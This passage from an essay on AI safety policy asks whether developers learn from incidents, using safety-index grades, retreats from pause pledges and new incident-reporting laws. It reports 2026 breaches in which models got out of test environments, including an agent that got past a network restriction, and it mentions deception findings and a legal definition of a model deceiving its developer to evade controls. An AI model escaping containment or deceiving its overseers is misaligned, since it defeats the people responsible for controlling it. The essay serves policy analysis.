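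OpenAI's record suggests that one scare is not enough to teach a developer how to prevent another. The company restarted its largest run on 28 August. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside service, the Press Trust of India reported that month. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. It responded faster and more broadly than it had the first time, so it had learned something about how to react, but it had not learned how to prevent the failure despite having a recent one to study.

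### New entrants on paper

The best independent comparison of old and new developers is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on a scale from 0 to 4.3, where 4.0 is an A, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The institute still listed this edition as current in early December.

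| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | No |
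| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

The experts' grades average 2.07 for the four older developers and 0.58 for the four new entrants. Alibaba Cloud, which they also graded, scored 0.87. Among the new entrants, only xAI has published a safety framework, a document in which a company explains which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. The reviewers thought the framework's thresholds had little force because nobody at xAI has a defined authority to act on them.

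The gap in testing before release is wider still. The Future of Life Institute searched each company's published documents for tests of dangers such as whether a model deceives its developers or can speed up AI research by itself. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta describe tests for both. The institute found neither test in the documents for the flagship models of Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral. xAI tested for deception and for telling users what they want to hear, and reported that its Grok 4.1 model was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor. It published no data on whether the model can speed up AI research, one of the omissions that a reviewer called "gaping holes".

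The older companies also have gaps in their testing. None of the nine companies ran a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model would help a person do harm. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely. A dangerous model could do harm during those weeks of internal use.

The two groups differ least on incident reporting. The institute found no commitment from xAI or Mistral to report incidents to a government. But OpenAI said in its answers to the institute's survey that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body. Google says only that it aims to share information with governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk. Anthropic has published a procedure for classifying incidents and reporting them within legal deadlines. Regulations from 2023 require the Chinese companies to report unlawful content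 and misuse to the authorities, but no binding national rule covers the extreme risks of frontier models.

### What the grades can't show

The learning hypothesis predicts that new entrants will improve as they gain experience, but no new entrant's grade rose between the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the next edition. xAI and DeepSeek fell from D to F, and Z.ai fell from D to D-. However, six months is a short time, and the index had also changed, with two new measures and one new reviewer.

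Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. The improvement came before anyone knew about the breach in its tests, so it can't be a reaction to the breach. The reviewers connect it with the new leaders Meta installed in 2025. Alexandr Wang, who took charge of Meta's most advanced AI work, had written before he joined about the danger of AI helping rogue actors build biological weapons. The improvement therefore probably came from the change of leaders rather than from learning.

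xAI is the reverse. Its founder, Elon Musk, called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, nine years before he started the company, and in 2026 he told a jury that it could kill everyone. Yet the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. A leader can be frightened for years without his organization adopting any of the routines that his fear would suggest.

The index measures companies' disclosures better than their conduct. The Future of Life Institute admits that it has to assume official reports are true and often can't tell poor transparency from poor safety. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any model behaves in use. Four of the nine companies, including xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer the survey. Some of the silence has causes unrelated to safety. Reuters reported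 in 2025 that the Chinese government had told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval.

The breaches illustrate this weakness. By the time the institute closed its evidence on 3 June, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had already entered other companies' systems. None of this was public, so the reviewers ranked those four companies first to fourth, in that order, without knowing about it. The breaches don't mean these companies are less safe than DeepSeek or Mistral, because a company can have this particular accident only if it commissions demanding outside tests, and can report one only if somebody is looking at the logs. As with small nuclear arsenals, a developer may have had few accidents only because it had few opportunities for them.

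Mistral told AFP that the index does not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The company publishes open models, which anyone can download and modify. Mistral has a point, since outsiders can examine an open model without permission, and a grade based on company documents barely reflects that. But a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in an open model can't get the copies back, whereas the air force could take a faulty bomb off alert and OpenAI can withdraw a model from its own servers.

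The index did not grade Moonshot or Xiaomi. The institute chose its companies partly from a ranking of models made on 11 April 2026, so any developer that rose later had to wait for the next edition. Outsiders therefore have the least information about the newest entrants, which are the developers to worry about if the hypothesis is right.

### Months instead of years

The first five nuclear states emerged over nineteen years, and Khrushchev had long-range missiles for almost four years before the Cuban missile crisis frightened him. AI developers follow each other much faster. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave it only to a few trusted organizations. Eighty days later, on 26 June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, which worried the US government for much the same reason.

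Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has estimated that the best open models are only months behind the frontier. Suppose a new developer of one of these models is four months behind. Google's model broke into three companies in May, so this developer would have had until September to learn from the failure. But Google did not confirm the breaches until 18 September, about when the developer would have been testing a comparable model.

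A developer can copy a software fix in an afternoon, while the United States took years to refit its bombs. A contractor that corrects its test environment corrects it for all its customers at once. Irregular says that it has no outstanding problems and is preparing a technical guide to running such tests safely, according to StartupCafe. If Irregular publishes the guide, xAI and Mistral could apply it without having had a breach. But lessons that require a change of goals, or of the people in charge, probably don't spread any faster between companies than they did between states, because a company that is always 80 days from losing its lead has little time to reconsider its aims.

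### The pledge Anthropic dropped

An AI company can also start out careful and become less so. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Anthropic made the pledge without an accident to prompt it, which seemed to contradict the claim that caution needs a crisis. In February 2026, a new version of the policy replaced that pledge. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company now recommends safety measures for the whole industry but does not commit to following them alone, and promises only to consider a pause.

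The reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned their commitments to pause, in some cases by making those commitments depend on what competitors do. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this means that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put anything durable in its place.

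The 80-day gap helps explain the retreat. If a rival is 80 days behind, a company that pauses alone for longer than that loses its lead, and the world gets a similar model anyway from a developer that didn't pause. A company can accept this reasoning and still think the danger is as great as it ever did. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time and could verify it. Neither offered to go first. Their position is close to that of a state that would give up its missiles if its enemy did.

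Weeks later, both companies did unilaterally pause parts of their work. The breaches led to pauses that the old pledges could no longer bring about. This is limited evidence for the first claim, because the pauses covered only certain kinds of training and testing, and most lasted a few weeks. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept its original pledge, since it never declared that the conditions for a pause had been met.

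Anthropic also acted cautiously without an accident or breach to prompt it. In April it restricted Mythos because of its own evaluation results, giving up sales to a wider public. The restriction, like the coded locks that Kennedy ordered for weapons in Europe, responded to a danger that people could easily imagine. They found it harder to imagine that the test environment itself would fail.

### Whether rules can replace experience

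A rule lets a newcomer act on a lesson it has not learned itself. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Mythos and a related Anthropic model on national security grounds, then lifted the restrictions on 30 June. By then it had also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners so that officials could assess it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. The government had applied what it learned from one company's model to another's within weeks, without OpenAI needing a scare of its own. But the request was improvised, and it would have had little effect on a developer in Hangzhou or Paris, or on one that had already published its model for anyone to download.

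Written rules are more predictable. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use fines to enforce the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Companies can meet many of these duties by following a code of practice. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Future of Life Institute summarizes what each law requires after an incident.

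| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity; a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if they threaten imminent death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if they threaten imminent death or serious injury |

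Google took seven weeks to confirm its breaches publicly, so these deadlines look like a large improvement. They might have made no difference. California and New York define a critical safety incident as one of four events:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
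- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

As far as anyone has reported, the breaches of 2026 injured nobody and the models did not deceive their developers to get out, so none of the breaches clearly fits the list. European regulators may have more room to act because their code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but a company could still argue that its own breach was not serious. The two American laws are written for accidents. Sandia's engineers learned mostly from near misses, so a law that applies only after an injury excludes most of the evidence that could help prevent one.

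Reports to a regulator also don't reach other developers unless the regulator passes them on. Google, for example, told the authorities long before most of its competitors could read about the incident. Like the military operators Sagan studied, a company that expects blame is likely to hide its mistakes. A regulator that published the causes of each incident without naming the company might therefore get more candid reports and spread the lessons further.

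Illinois's SB 315 instead requires independent audits of frontier developers. Auditors can look for faults before they do harm, so of the measures in these laws, audits come closest to substituting for experience. A competent auditor might have asked Irregular to prove that its test environment was sealed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, while a trade association that includes Google and Meta opposed it. Auditors would face the same shortage of specialists that left four companies dependent on a contractor with 35 employees, and if the same few firms audit every developer, they could all miss the same fault.

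The breaches also led to a bill in Congress. Republicans and Democrats introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to stop, limit or suspend their models, StartupCafe reports. An accident has again made it harder to put off a known remedy. The requirement would be difficult to meet for open models, because the developer can't shut down a copy running on somebody else's computer.

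The rules may also miss some newcomers. California's apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, a threshold that companies with more efficient training methods may not have reached. A Chinese company that offers no service in Europe or the United States can ignore both sets of laws. A company with no published framework and no staff assigned to write one may comply on paper only. The institute's reviewers worried that even the largest developers would treat the new duties as a formality.

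Developers could share lessons voluntarily. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to tell each other about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that members had shared such information, but it did not say which companies had done so or what they had shared. Three months later the same four companies had the same accident in the same tests. The agreement could not help because none of them yet knew what had happened, though it might help next time. The Future of Life Institute found no sign that xAI or Mistral takes part in any such arrangement, and it lists none for DeepSeek or Z.ai. These companies have the most to learn from others' experience, but they would still have to rely on the news to find out about the next breach.
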